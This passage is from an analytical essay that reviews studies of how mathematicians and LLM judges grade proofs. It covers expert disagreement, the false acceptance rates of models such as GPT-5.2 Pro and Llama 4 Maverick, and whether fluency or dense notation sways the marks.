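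Inglis and Alcock offer two explanations for disagreements like these. Some mathematicians may have noticed a problem that others overlooked, in which case a short conversation should settle the matter. Or mathematicians may have different standards for how much a proof can leave to the reader. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) examined this in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* by asking 109 research-active mathematicians to judge one purported proof in undergraduate calculus. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the proof. Most of those who accepted it kept their verdict after the researchers showed them a reason other mathematicians had given for rejecting it.

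This suggests that the mathematicians had different standards, since people who had merely missed something should change their minds when someone points it out. It doesn't quite settle the question, because people also defend conclusions they have already reached, as many did with the bat-and-ball puzzle. The mathematicians who rejected the proof were also more confident than those who accepted it, so some who accepted it may have had doubts about the gap and let it pass.

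A similar study found much more agreement. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. The mathematicians split over a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, but they regarded both as unusual and knew that colleagues might disagree with them. There was a strong consensus that the typical proofs, which used standard methods, were valid. The two studies' results are easier to reconcile if mathematicians mostly agree about a clear error or a complete proof, but disagree when an argument leaves something out. They may also value a proof differently. Inglis and Aberdein, in *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, found widespread disagreement about one proof's precision, beauty, intricacy and usefulness.

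Only a missed error gives good reason to suspect attribute substitution. A marker who passes argument 6 has accepted a false rule, which raises the question of what made the rule look acceptable. Markers who pass argument 3, however, may have checked it properly.

### How professors assign points

Most marking requires a score, so graders must also decide how many marks to deduct for each fault. *When Wrong Answers Receive Top Grades* (Eisenkraft and Eisenkraft) gives the example of a student who reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes, which happens to give the right answer. Graders asked to mark this out of 5 disagreed so much that no more than 35% of them gave the same mark. They probably disagreed about how much credit a right answer deserves when the method is nonsense, since it is unlikely that many of them thought the method was sound.

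In *Mathematics Professors’ Evaluation of Students’ Proofs*, Moore (2016) had four professors mark seven proofs of elementary theorems by undergraduates. Their scores differed by at least 3 points out of 10 on five of the seven. Moore says marking requires difficult judgments about how serious an error is and what the student was thinking when making it. In *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics*, Gohr, Lawn and colleagues (2026) attribute the differences in Moore's study more to disagreement about the seriousness of mistakes than to failures to assess the proofs correctly.

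The four professors agreed that logical correctness, clarity, fluency and evidence of understanding mattered most in a well-written proof, and all gave little weight to notation, layout, grammar and punctuation in the score. Even without a deliberate deduction, notation could still affect a mark by influencing how much a professor thinks the student understood, possibly without the professor being aware of it.

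Miller, Infante and Weber (2018), in *How mathematicians assign points to student proofs*, studied gaps in proofs by interviewing nine mathematicians at one American university. The mathematicians saw proofs of three propositions, each in a complete version and a shortened one. One proposition was that some run of 100 consecutive whole numbers contains no primes. Its proof uses 101!, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to 101, and notes that 101! + 2 is a multiple of 2, 101! + 3 is a multiple of 3, and so on up to 101! + 101. The shortened proofs left out small details, such as the definition of a new variable. All nine could follow the shortened proofs and judge whether they were valid, but the scores varied, partly according to whether the supposed author was an instructor or a student.

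*The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* (Davies, Miller and Infante, 2021), a second analysis of the same interviews, found that marks for student work also depended on the course's aims, the technical detail the instructor expected and the type of assessment. One mathematician would have accepted the shortened proof about primes from a student of real analysis, a more advanced subject, but found it less convincing from a student on an introductory proof course.

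Deducting marks for a missing justification is a sensible way to teach, because the mark tells students whether they have shown what the course wants them to show, and a beginner who omits a justification may not know it. But it means that the professor's target attribute is not simply validity. If a researcher later compares an LLM judge with such marks, the model could lose points for judging only validity, even if that is what it was asked to judge.

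### How well expert graders agree

*IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) reports how often people agreed when grading AI solutions to research-level mathematics problems. The mathematician who wrote each problem was asked to grade the models' solutions from 0 (no progress) to 3 (complete). For 18 of the problems, several people graded the same solutions independently, which produced 144 pairs of grades. The two grades were identical in 56.2% of pairs and within one point in 89.6%.

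Unweighted Cohen's kappa, which counts all disagreements equally, was 0.40. Chance alone would have produced about 27% exact agreement, and the graders achieved 40% of the possible improvement over that.

The graders also answered yes-or-no questions about each solution. They agreed most often, 93.7% of the time, on whether the final result was correct, which was the easiest question to check. The question closest to validity was whether the solution contained incorrect logic, and they agreed on it only 66.7% of the time, the lowest figure of the eight categories. That is not impressive, because two people who answered at random but said yes equally often would agree at least half the time. The theory predicts that people will substitute the easier question for the harder one in roughly this situation, though the figures do not show that anyone did.

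Some of the disagreement arose because graders didn't know a specialised field well enough. Schmitt and colleagues found that the second person to grade a solution had sometimes failed it because they didn't know that a result it cited existed and applied. The researchers expect the problem's own author to make this mistake less often, which seems reasonable.

Markers can disagree often even on easier mathematics. Gohr and colleagues were building an AI teaching assistant for first-year students at Imperial College London. Three experienced students wrote 65 answers to exercises on number systems and vector geometry, some with deliberate mistakes. Two independent rounds of human marking, on a scale from 0 to 5, gave the same mark to 32.3% of the answers and came within one mark on 72.3%. The correlation between the two rounds was 0.49.

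At the other extreme, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues had five experts with competition experience grade 435 model-written solutions from 0 to 7 for *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*. The experts agreed on over 90% of the solutions that more than one of them graded. That figure may not be comparable with the others, since researchers can count either identical or close grades as agreement. These experts also had a marking scheme for each problem, which listed the key steps and the points for each. Ma and colleagues regard partial credit as highly subjective without one. A scheme sets in advance how many points an error should lose, which was the main thing Moore's professors disagreed about. However, examiners who use one can be drawn into looking for the listed steps instead of following the argument.

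### Can human grades serve as the truth?

Low agreement limits how well any judge can appear to do. Suppose that each grade is the solution's true merit plus an error, and that the two graders' errors are independent and of similar size. If V is the variance of true merit and E the variance of the errors, the correlation between the graders is

r = V / (V + E),

and the correlation between one grader and the truth is √r. For the Imperial College markers, r = 0.49 and √r = 0.70. On these assumptions, a judge that was always right would correlate only 0.70 with a single round of marking.

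Gohr and colleagues dealt with this by having one of their team review every disagreement and settle on a final mark. In the best version of their system, grades that other models inferred from its feedback had a correlation of at least 0.57 with these final marks. This does not show that the system marks better than a person, because the humans' 0.49 compares two sets of uncorrected marks, each with its own errors, whereas the 0.57 compares the system with corrected marks. One person's marks might well do better than 0.57 against final marks that the person had no part in settling.

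Graders can agree closely and still be wrong, because their errors may not be independent. If two graders both mistake polish for validity, they will agree with each other, and a model that makes the same mistake will agree with both. Averaging the scores of more graders of the same kind would reduce their random errors but not the shared one.

So a study of substitution should not rely on ordinary marks to decide which proofs are invalid. The safest cases are those with a specific false statement and a counterexample to it, such as 9 for the rule in argument 6. A marker who passes that argument is wrong, however many others also pass it. For something like argument 3, it would be more honest to report how the experts split, or to tell the judge beforehand whether a proof may use Euclid's lemma without mentioning it.

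## How often language models accept invalid proofs

An LLM judge receives a purported proof, usually with the problem and grading instructions, and sometimes with a marking scheme or reference solution. It returns a verdict or a mark, often with a written explanation, and researchers compare this result with the mark that human experts gave the same proof. Researchers say that a judge accepted an invalid proof when it passed a proof the experts failed. This counts as the judge's error even if the experts were mistaken or the gap they found is disputed.

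### Seven judges and 1,300 university-level proofs

Gonzalez and colleagues had specialists and LLM judges grade the same university-level proofs, and they give the most detailed results on false acceptance. The problems cover ten subjects, from differential equations to graph theory. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, o3-deep-research and GPT-5 Pro wrote the proofs. The seven LLM judges were GPT-5.2 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Grok 4, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick. All these models came out by the end of 2025.

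The prompt told each judge to act as a "strict academic evaluator" and grade only by the marking scheme. The judge had to return only a number, and a second prompt then asked it to justify that number. Grading before explaining might encourage snap judgments. When the researchers let judges write a critique, the judges often identified serious flaws but still gave the proofs generous marks. Asking for a plain pass or fail didn't remove the leniency either.

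The specialists passed 67.7% of the proofs. Three of the judges compare with them as follows:

| Judge | Pass rate | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2.5% |

(The two approximate figures follow from the others. Llama 4 Maverick, for instance, passed 74.8% of the 32.3% of proofs that were invalid, which is 24.2% of all proofs. The other 66.0% that it passed must be valid, out of 67.7%.)

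DeepSeek-V3's pass rate is the closest to the specialists', but it misjudges about 21 proofs in a typical batch of 100. About 68 of the 100 are valid and 32 are invalid. DeepSeek-V3 fails 8 of the valid proofs and passes 13 of the invalid ones. These errors partly cancel, so it passes only 4 or 5 more proofs than it should.

Llama 4 Maverick's acceptance of a proof is only weak evidence that the proof is valid. A proof from this collection has a 68% chance of being valid, and that rises to only 73% if Llama 4 Maverick accepts it. Acceptance by GPT-5.2 Pro, which had the lowest false acceptance rate, raises the chance to 83%.

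Some of these false acceptances are probably disagreements about how serious a flaw is. On the specialists' scale, a proof with one small, isolated mistake scores 0.75 and fails, while a proof with one small oversight, such as a missing edge case, scores 0.9 and passes. A judge could find the same flaw as the specialist and still pass the proof. This may matter quite a lot, because many of the models' proofs in analysis seem to have scored 0.75. The professors in Moore's study also disagreed more about how serious mistakes were than about whether there were any.

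Other cases are harder to excuse. One problem asked for a construction on a graph drawn in the plane, and the construction works only if the graph is connected. The human expert gave 0.5 to a proof that never assumed this. A Claude model gave it 0.9 and praised its structure, without mentioning the missing assumption.

The judges were lenient in some fields but not in others. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's average mark was 0.36 above the specialists' and Qwen 2.5 Max's was 0.30 above. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3's average mark was 0.14 below the specialists' and Grok 4's was 0.15 below. Gonzalez and colleagues think that specialists accept unstated steps in standard contour integral calculations, whereas the models penalize missing derivations. If so, the models were applying a stricter standard of completeness.

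I would not put much weight on the size of the complex-analysis result. When the researchers checked which problems had solutions online, they could classify 214 of the 272, and only six of those were in complex analysis. Still, DeepSeek-V3's overall false rejection rate of 12.3% doesn't depend on one subject, and a general tendency to say yes can't explain it. The same model passes two-fifths of the invalid proofs and fails an eighth of the valid ones, so making it stricter across the board would reduce one error at the expense of the other. (A stricter marking scheme did roughly this to DeepSeek-V3.)

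### When nearly all the work is valid

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) report an even stronger tendency to accept, which they call agreeableness bias. Gonzalez and colleagues cite this bias as the same phenomenon they found, but here the models judged feedback on programs rather than mathematics. Language models wrote the feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and human experts decided whether each piece was valid. Feedback was invalid if, for example, it proposed a wrong correction or referred to code that wasn't in the program. Fourteen models then judged the same feedback.

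Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Overall accuracy hides this almost completely. If 90% of the work is valid, a judge with exactly those rates has an accuracy of

0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.889,

or about 89%, which sounds respectable. Accepting everything without reading it would score 90%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback, the most of the fourteen models, but it accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. If 90% of the items it judged were valid, its accuracy would be about 81%, and someone choosing a judge by accuracy would therefore reject the model that catches the most errors.

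The judges still missed most of the invalid feedback when their votes were combined. A majority vote rejected only 19.2% of it. Jain and colleagues then rejected any item that at least four of the fourteen judges had voted to reject. This rule caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so the rejection rates are sensitive to mistakes by the human experts. If the experts wrongly called one item in every hundred invalid, those items would make up 13% of the invalid group, and a judge that correctly accepted them would be marked wrong. That is far too few to explain why judges accepted three-quarters of the group. But I wouldn't assume the 25% rejection rate applies to proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 rejected about 60% of the invalid proofs in the university-level study, and of the judges in the table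 above, only Llama 4 Maverick resembles Jain and colleagues' typical judge.

### Good averages from unreliable grades

Some studies of LLM judges report agreement with experts that looks close to perfect. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) describes an automatic grader, built from Gemini 2.5 Pro, for problems like those at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. The grader received the problem, the candidate's proof, a reference solution and grading guidelines specific to the problem. It graded 840 solutions, one per problem from each of 14 models on 60 problems. The correlation between the models' average grades from the grader and from human experts was 0.96 on the 30 basic problems and 0.93 on the 30 advanced ones.

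These correlations show that the grader can rank models, but they are much weaker evidence that it can grade a particular proof. If the grader's errors were independent and typically 2 points in either direction on a 7-point problem, the typical error in an average over 30 problems would be 2/√30, or about 0.37 points. The models' average scores on the advanced problems ranged from about 0.2 to 4.6 points, so errors of that size would hardly change the ranking. Consistent leniency would not change it either, because adding a point to every grade leaves a correlation unchanged.

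Averages could also hide substitution. If stronger models write proofs that are both more polished and more often valid, a grader that judged only polish could rank the models well without checking any steps. On 170 of the developers' internal systems, which may well have been harder to tell apart, the correlation fell to 0.87.

Luong and colleagues therefore also compared the 840 grades one by one, using a confusion matrix of the human and automatic grades (correct, almost correct, partial or incorrect). The automatic grader most often confused incorrect and partial solutions, which would not change whether a solution passed or failed. But it sometimes missed errors in the overall logic of a proof, and sometimes marked down correct solutions for being unconventional. The researchers recommend using it alongside human graders when individual grades matter.

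They also released *IMO-GradingBench*, a set of 1,000 graded solutions that models have to sort into the same four categories without a reference solution or guidelines. The best model, o3, chose the right category 54.0% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 44.3% of the time. Guessing would be right about 25% of the time. The drop from 0.96 to 54% has two causes, since the task is about single solutions and the judge has less information.

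The gap between averages and single grades also appears outside mathematics. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had three leading models judge the work of 32 others on 100 tasks. The judges' rankings of the 32 models had a rank correlation of 0.99, but their scores for individual pieces of work had a correlation of only 0.72. The judges could still all be wrong, since these figures measure only how closely they agreed.

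### Judges that come close to human accuracy

Individual verdicts can be much better than the university-level results suggest. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 human judges, most of whom had competed at the IMO or nearly qualified for it, grade 5,062 model-written proofs as correct or incorrect. Most of the problems came from high-school competitions. The researchers then tested LLM judges on 292 of the proofs, 36% of which were correct.

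GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict on 89.3% of them, or 90.8% when it judged each proof five times and the majority decided. Where two people had graded the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time. This comparison is fairer than it may look, because in both cases the question is how often one judge agrees with one fallible human verdict. If two people each err with probability p, independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

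0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²,

which gives p ≈ 5%. On the same assumption, GPT-5's own error rate comes out at about 6%. Most disagreements between the human graders came from errors that one of them had overlooked, and clearer instructions could not have fixed those.

Weaker models did far worse. GPT-4.1 was right 61.4% of the time, less than the 64% it would have scored by rejecting every proof.

GPT-5's accuracy sets an upper limit on its false acceptance rate. GPT-5 was wrong on 10.7% of the proofs. Even if every error was an acceptance, the rate would be 10.7/64, or about 17%, which is less than half of GPT-5.2 Pro's 38.0% on university-level proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro is the newer model and is unlikely to be the worse judge, so the gap probably comes from differences between the studies. Competition problems may be easier to check, and the invalid solutions to them may contain more obvious errors.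 Dekoninck and colleagues also worked hard to write clear prompts and asked only for a binary verdict. The two studies differ in so many ways that I don't think anyone can say which difference matters most. It seems clear that a model has no single false acceptance rate that holds for all proofs.

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, August 2026) found that even cheap models can grade proofs well when given a reference solution. The judges graded a sample of 200 proofs from *IMO-GradingBench*, with 6 or 7 points out of 7 counting as a pass. GPT-OSS-120B, a model that anyone can download, agreed with the human pass or fail grade on 87.5% of the proofs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash agreed on 86.0%, Claude Opus 4.7 on 85.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 84.0%. These differences are too small to rank the models, but grading the sample cost $0.32 with GPT-OSS-120B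 and $32.45 with Claude Opus 4.7.

Grayzel then ran three cheap judges on all 1,000 proofs, 659 of which the human graders had failed. The counts work out like this:

| Judge or rule | Invalid proofs passed (of 659) | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-4-31B | 183 | 28% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | 18% | 11% |
| Majority of the three | 107 | 16% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63 | 10% | 19% |
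| All three must pass it | 45 | 7% | 22% |

The false acceptance rate varies fourfold, while overall accuracy only ranges from 80% to 88%. Much of the variation reflects a choice between accepting fewer invalid proofs and rejecting fewer valid ones. For example, requiring all three judges to pass a proof rejects most invalid proofs, but also more than a fifth of valid ones.

Of the 45 invalid proofs that all three judges passed, 32 had a human grade of 4 or 5, which suggests that most were substantial attempts with gaps and few were nonsense. The judges could only answer 0, 1, 6 or 7, so a judge that would have given a proof 5 had to choose between 1 and a passing grade of 6.

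It's less clear how much the reference solution helped. In April 2026, *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* by Naik, Shabadi and colleagues tested similar models without one and found that the smaller models were up to about 10 percentage points less accurate than the leading ones. The smaller models' false acceptance rate was 13.3 points higher on average, while their false rejection rate was within about a point of the leading models' rate. Grayzel suggests that a reference solution closes the gap because it leaves the judge less to work out. But when Dekoninck and colleagues tested this directly, GPT-5's accuracy was 89.3% without the official solution and 89.0% with it. The changes for the other models were also small and not statistically significant, although the smallest model gained the most, at 4.7 points. Naik and colleagues also counted only a perfect 7 as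 correct in *IMO-GradingBench*, which could have made their task harder.

### Results from October 2026

Newer judges are still not reliable. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models in October 2026 and reported their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of valid proofs accepted and the share of invalid proofs rejected. A judge that accepts every proof scores 50%, however many of the proofs are valid. On *IMO-GradingBench*, without a reference solution, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 85.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 83.2%, Claude Opus 5 81.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 80.7%. On *Hard2Verify*, another set of model-written solutions, the four scored between 81.0% and 86.0%.

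A balanced accuracy of 85.4% means that the false acceptance and false rejection rates add up to about 29%. If they were equal, each would be a little under 15%. GPT-5.2 Pro's results on the university-level proofs give a balanced accuracy of about 77%, but the problems were different, so comparing the two figures is a poor way to measure progress. The October tests did not include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, so they may understate what the best judges could do by December 2026.

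Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also built a test of 200 proofs whose labels come from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. In one set of runs, all four commercial models disagreed with the labels on the same 26 proofs. The models may share a blind spot, but some of the labels are probably wrong. Claude Opus 5 checked 30 steps that the procedure had marked as errors in each of the two most common categories of mathematical error, and judged 13 in each category to be sound.

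The usefulness of a judge also depends on how many lost valid proofs its user can tolerate. In research, valid solutions to hard problems may be rare, and discarding one is a serious loss. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) therefore asked what share of invalid solutions a judge could reject while losing no more than 5% of the valid ones. They used weaker models to imitate a judge assessing solutions to problems beyond its ability.

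On two of the three test sets, a single verdict from GPT-OSS-120B could meet the condition only by accepting every solution. On the third, from *Hard2Verify*, it rejected 54.4% of the invalid solutions. Collecting many verdicts on each solution, and rejecting it only if enough were negative, raised the share of invalid solutions rejected to between 36% and 69%.

The zeros are less bad than they sound because the test sets were small. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), they contained only 50, 37 and 35 valid solutions. On the smallest set, a judge that wrongly rejects two valid solutions has lost 5.7% of them, which exceeds the limit. The zeros therefore show that a single verdict from a weak judge is too coarse for this purpose, not that the judge can't tell valid solutions from invalid ones. When Nie and colleagues allowed the same model to wrongly reject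 10% of the valid solutions in that set, it rejected 43.3% of the invalid ones.

### What a false acceptance rate leaves open

These rates do not show why a judge passed a bad proof. Naik and colleagues read the explanations that came with wrong acceptances and found two common patterns. In one, the judge repeated the proof's faulty reasoning and endorsed it. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, accepted an invalid way of combining inequalities without examining it further. In the other, the judge invented a missing justification and passed the proof as if the author had supplied it. A judge that did this with "6 divides n × n, so 6 divides n" would be acting like the generous reader who fills in the argument through 2 and 3. In this second pattern, the judge appears to have worked on the mathematics, so it is not obvious that it relied on a cue instead of checking.

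Gonzalez and colleagues favour a different explanation, that Llama 4 Maverick approved proofs because they were coherent on the surface. They may be right, and two of their seven judges tended to give higher marks to proofs with denser mathematical typesetting. But in their main procedure, judges gave the mark before writing their justification, so praise for a proof's structure is weak evidence that the structure led to the mark.

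*GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea and colleagues, 2026) found that human graders and an automated judge differed most over graph-theory proofs that were wordy or nearly complete. The disagreement over wordy proofs might mean that length impressed one side more than the other. One would expect disagreement over nearly complete proofs if the two sides simply penalized gaps differently. With only 11 proof problems, it would be hard to separate these explanations. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) plants known errors in solutions, which shows more clearly what a judge misses, but not what it relied on instead.

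The most suggestive examples involve no proof. Some models in the university-level study failed to produce an answer, and their submissions contained only a restatement of the problem and an error message. Human graders gave these zero. GPT-5.2 Pro, the judge with the lowest false acceptance rate, repeatedly gave them 0.25 or 0.5, and in one case its stated reason was "including the correct problem context and formatting". It can't have overlooked a bad step or repaired a gap, because there was no argument to check. Both marks are below the pass line of 0.9, so these cases don't add to its false acceptance rate.

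## Presentation: notation, layout and ease of reading

GPT-5.2 Pro gave marks for formatting to an error message that contained no mathematics. A real proof has both mathematics and presentation, and the presentation can affect a reader in two nearly opposite ways. People tend to believe what is easy to read, so clear layout and familiar wording can make a proof more believable. But a reader who can't follow heavy notation may mistake the difficulty for depth.

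Judges might favour an argument because its heavy notation impresses them or because it is easy to read. Together, these explanations could account for almost any result, which was Gigerenzer's complaint about heuristics in general. But the two explanations differ in who should be affected. Heavy notation should impress only people who can't read it, while ease of reading could in principle sway anyone.

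### Why easy reading feels like truth

Processing fluency is the feeling of ease or effort that accompanies mental work. *Fluency, prediction and motivation* distinguishes perceptual fluency, the ease of recognising what is on the page, from conceptual fluency, the ease of working out what it means. Neat typesetting mostly helps perceptual fluency, and familiar wording mostly helps conceptual fluency.

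The psychologists Reber and Schwarz showed people true and false factual statements in colours that stood out well or badly against a white background. As *Processing of veracity cues* reports, people judged the faint statements true at about the rate expected by chance. They judged the clear ones true more often than that, whether or not they were true. This looks like attribute substitution, with "Does this read easily?" standing in for "Is this true?" (Psychologists have also tried to turn the effect around, using hard-to-read fonts to make people think harder.)

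Relying on ease can be reasonable. *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency* notes that feelings of ease are right often enough for people to trust them instinctively. According to *People with Easier to Pronounce Names Promote Truthiness of Claims*, these feelings matter most when people have little knowledge or other useful information. They should therefore usually matter more to a first-year student judging a proof in number theory than to a number theorist.

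The experiments closest to mathematics are in *The use of heuristics in intuitive mathematical judgment* (Reber, Brun and Mitterndorfer, 2008). Participants saw additions made of dot patterns and were asked to decide quickly whether each was correct. They were more likely to accept a sum when its patterns were symmetric.

Participants accepted more of the wrong sums as well as more of the right ones when the patterns were symmetric. Ease of counting alone doesn't seem to explain this, because it should also have helped them reject wrong sums. As in the earlier comparison between plain and polished proofs, a feature that helps judges check should widen the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, while a feature that replaces checking should raise both rates.

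The participants had to hurry, however, so they had almost no chance to correct their first impressions by reflecting. The experiments show that people can use a pleasing appearance as a sign of correctness in a mathematical task, but a marker with 45 minutes for a proof might have the same impression and then overrule it.

The faulty proof that if 6 divides n², then 6 divides n is easier to read than the valid one. It is short and introduces no new letters, while the valid proof needs several more steps and two new letters. The false rule in the faulty proof also resembles Euclid's lemma, so it will seem familiar to anyone who half remembers the lemma. It is probably common for a faulty proof to be easier to read, because one way to make a proof read smoothly is to leave out the difficult part.

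### Notation that impresses

*A Study of Proof Conceptions in Algebra* (Healy and Hoyles, 2000) surveyed high-attaining 14- and 15-year-olds in England. From ready-made arguments, the students chose the one closest to what they would write themselves and the one they thought would get the best mark. For themselves they preferred arguments they could evaluate and that explained something, which ruled out algebra. For the best mark they favoured algebra, and many chose an argument whose algebra made no sense.

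These answers are students' predictions of how teachers mark, and they may be wrong. Expecting algebra to earn high marks is also fairly sensible, since teachers present it as the proper way to prove general statements. Yet the most successful students in the survey wrote their own proofs in everyday language. If weaker students add symbols because they expect them to earn marks, algebra becomes a poorer sign of a valid proof, regardless of how teachers actually mark.

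In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) recruited 200 American adults online who reported having a postgraduate degree. Each read the abstracts of two published papers, one about food-sharing among foragers and the other about the job prospects of former prisoners, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One abstract, chosen at random, ended with an extra sentence about a mathematical model of "sequential effects", which included an equation. The sentence came from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and its symbols corresponded to nothing in either abstract.

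| Field of degree | Readers | Average gain from the equation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

Fluency can't explain the gains, because the equation made the abstract harder to understand. Eriksson suggests that people without mathematical training hold mathematics in too much awe and can't evaluate it critically, but did not test this. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read over 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100.

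The equation did not raise the average rating among readers with degrees in mathematics, science or technology, but this result is imprecise. Individual differences were large, and a 95% confidence interval for this group runs from about −6 to +3, so the equation may have raised their ratings slightly. The 16 medical graduates are too few to support any conclusion. It is odd that the mathematically trained readers didn't clearly mark the abstract down, since anyone who recognised the last sentence as gibberish had a good reason to do so. Some may have skipped that sentence.

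The other groups' ratings can be read more charitably, because the added sentence said that the researchers had developed a mathematical model, and a reader who trusted it could reasonably conclude that they had done more work. The manipulation therefore changed what the research seemed to contain as well as how it looked. Even so, a reader who knew enough to check the equation against the rest of the abstract would have found no connection, and the higher ratings came mainly from the people least likely to check.

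### A picture described in words

Expertise gave less protection in two experiments by Inglis and Mejía-Ramos, reported in *On the persuasiveness of visual arguments in mathematics*. The experiments used a visual argument for Young's inequality. The picture shows a curve rising from the origin and a rectangle of width a and height b with one corner at the origin. The inequality says that the area under the curve from 0 to a, plus the area to the left of the curve from height 0 to height b, is at least the area of the rectangle. The picture makes this easy to see, because the two regions together cover the rectangle.

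In the first experiment, 56 research mathematicians and 58 undergraduates saw either the picture alone or the picture with a paragraph describing it. They were asked to judge how well the evidence supported the claim, ignoring whether they already knew it to be true. Of the 28 mathematicians who had the paragraph, 19 answered that the evidence made the claim "definitely true", compared with 9 of the 28 who saw the picture alone. Among the undergraduates, 13 of 34 gave that answer with the paragraph and 2 of 24 without it.

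Inglis and Mejía-Ramos ran a second experiment, with 63 new participants, to test whether the paragraph had made the argument more convincing only by telling people where to look. This time, the group without text saw a picture with arrows pointing to the important features. The group with the paragraph still found the argument more convincing. The researchers suggest that mathematicians distrust arguments that rest on pictures, but less so when the same information also appears as text.

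The researchers regard the paragraph accompanying the picture as adding no deductive support, which is debatable. It explains that the second integral equals the area to the left of the curve because one function's graph is the rotated graph of the other. That is a warrant, and people who saw only the picture had to supply it themselves, since arrows can mark an area but can't explain why the integral equals it. A research mathematician would supply this reason almost at once, so the researchers' explanation seems more convincing for the mathematicians than for the students.

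These experiments show that wording can affect how much support experts see in an argument. They don't show that wording can make experts accept an invalid argument, since Young's inequality is true and the picture contains most of a proof.

### Neat and untidy handwriting

Handwriting experiments come closer to everyday marking. The researcher copies out the same text neatly and untidily, and different people score the two versions. *It Is More Than Just the Message* (Graham, Harris and Hebert, 2011) combined the results of many such experiments in a meta-analysis and found that markers gave higher scores to the more legible copies.

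Most of this evidence concerns essays, and it isn't clear how far it applies to mathematics. An essay's quality is partly a matter of impression, so neatness can easily affect the score. It can have less effect on the score of a proof with a false step, at least if the marker finds that step.

Legibility is part of the content in mathematics more than it is in essays. If the small 2 in n² slips down to the line, the marker has to guess whether the student meant n squared or n times 2. Marking down an ambiguous formula can be fair, so lower marks for untidy scripts would not by themselves show substitution. To test for substitution, an experimenter would need handwriting that is untidy but leaves no doubt about any symbol.

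Even for essays, easier reading doesn't always bring higher scores. In *Effects of Mode of Presentation on Essay Scores*, Powers and Farnum (1997) found, as earlier researchers had, that handwritten essays scored slightly higher than word-processed ones. Showing the essays on a screen or on paper made no difference. Print is usually easier to read than handwriting, so a simple fluency account predicts higher scores for the word-processed essays. Perhaps print makes mistakes easier to spot, or perhaps markers expect more of work that looks finished. If the second explanation is right, markers can adjust for a cue such as a finished look, and may even overcorrect.

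### Typeset notation and LLM judges

Mathematicians usually typeset formulas in LaTeX, a markup language in which the author types a command for each fraction, integral or Greek letter. People normally see the typeset formulas, but the judges in the university-level study received the commands themselves, so "layout" means something different for them than for a human marker.

Gonzalez and colleagues correlated the density of LaTeX in each proof with the marks from three of their judges. The correlation was 0.169 for Qwen 2.5 Max, 0.157 for Llama 4 Maverick and −0.036 for GPT-5.2 Pro, the last of which was not significantly different from zero. They interpret the two positive correlations as "proof by intimidation", a mathematicians' joke about arguments that succeed by looking formidable. This explanation is much closer to Eriksson's nonsense equation than to fluency.

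With over 1,300 proofs, the two positive correlations are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they are small. Density accounts for less than 3% of the variation in either judge's marks (the square of the correlation). Correlations of this size imply that the denser half of the proofs would average roughly a quarter of a standard deviation higher than the sparser half. GPT-5.2 Pro was also lenient, but its marks showed no positive correlation with density, so dense notation can't be the only cause of leniency.

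The correlations could also understate the influence of typesetting, because the researchers asked every model to write its proofs in LaTeX. A judge that favored anything typeset would have favored nearly all of the proofs, and differences in density would show little of this bias.

Proofs with denser LaTeX may also be better proofs, which could explain the effect. Gonzalez and colleagues describe the effect as independent of correctness, but their correlations don't control for proof quality. They did include the human mark in a regression testing whether judges favour proofs by models from the judges' own family. Adding LaTeX density to that regression would be a better test of whether density itself affects the judges' marks.

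GPT-5.2 Pro's result provides a rough substitute for that control. Its marks had a correlation of 0.69 with the human marks. Suppose that density has a correlation of q with the human marks, and that a judge responds to density only so far as it reflects what the humans were marking. The judge's marks should then have a correlation with density of about

(the judge's correlation with the human marks) × q.

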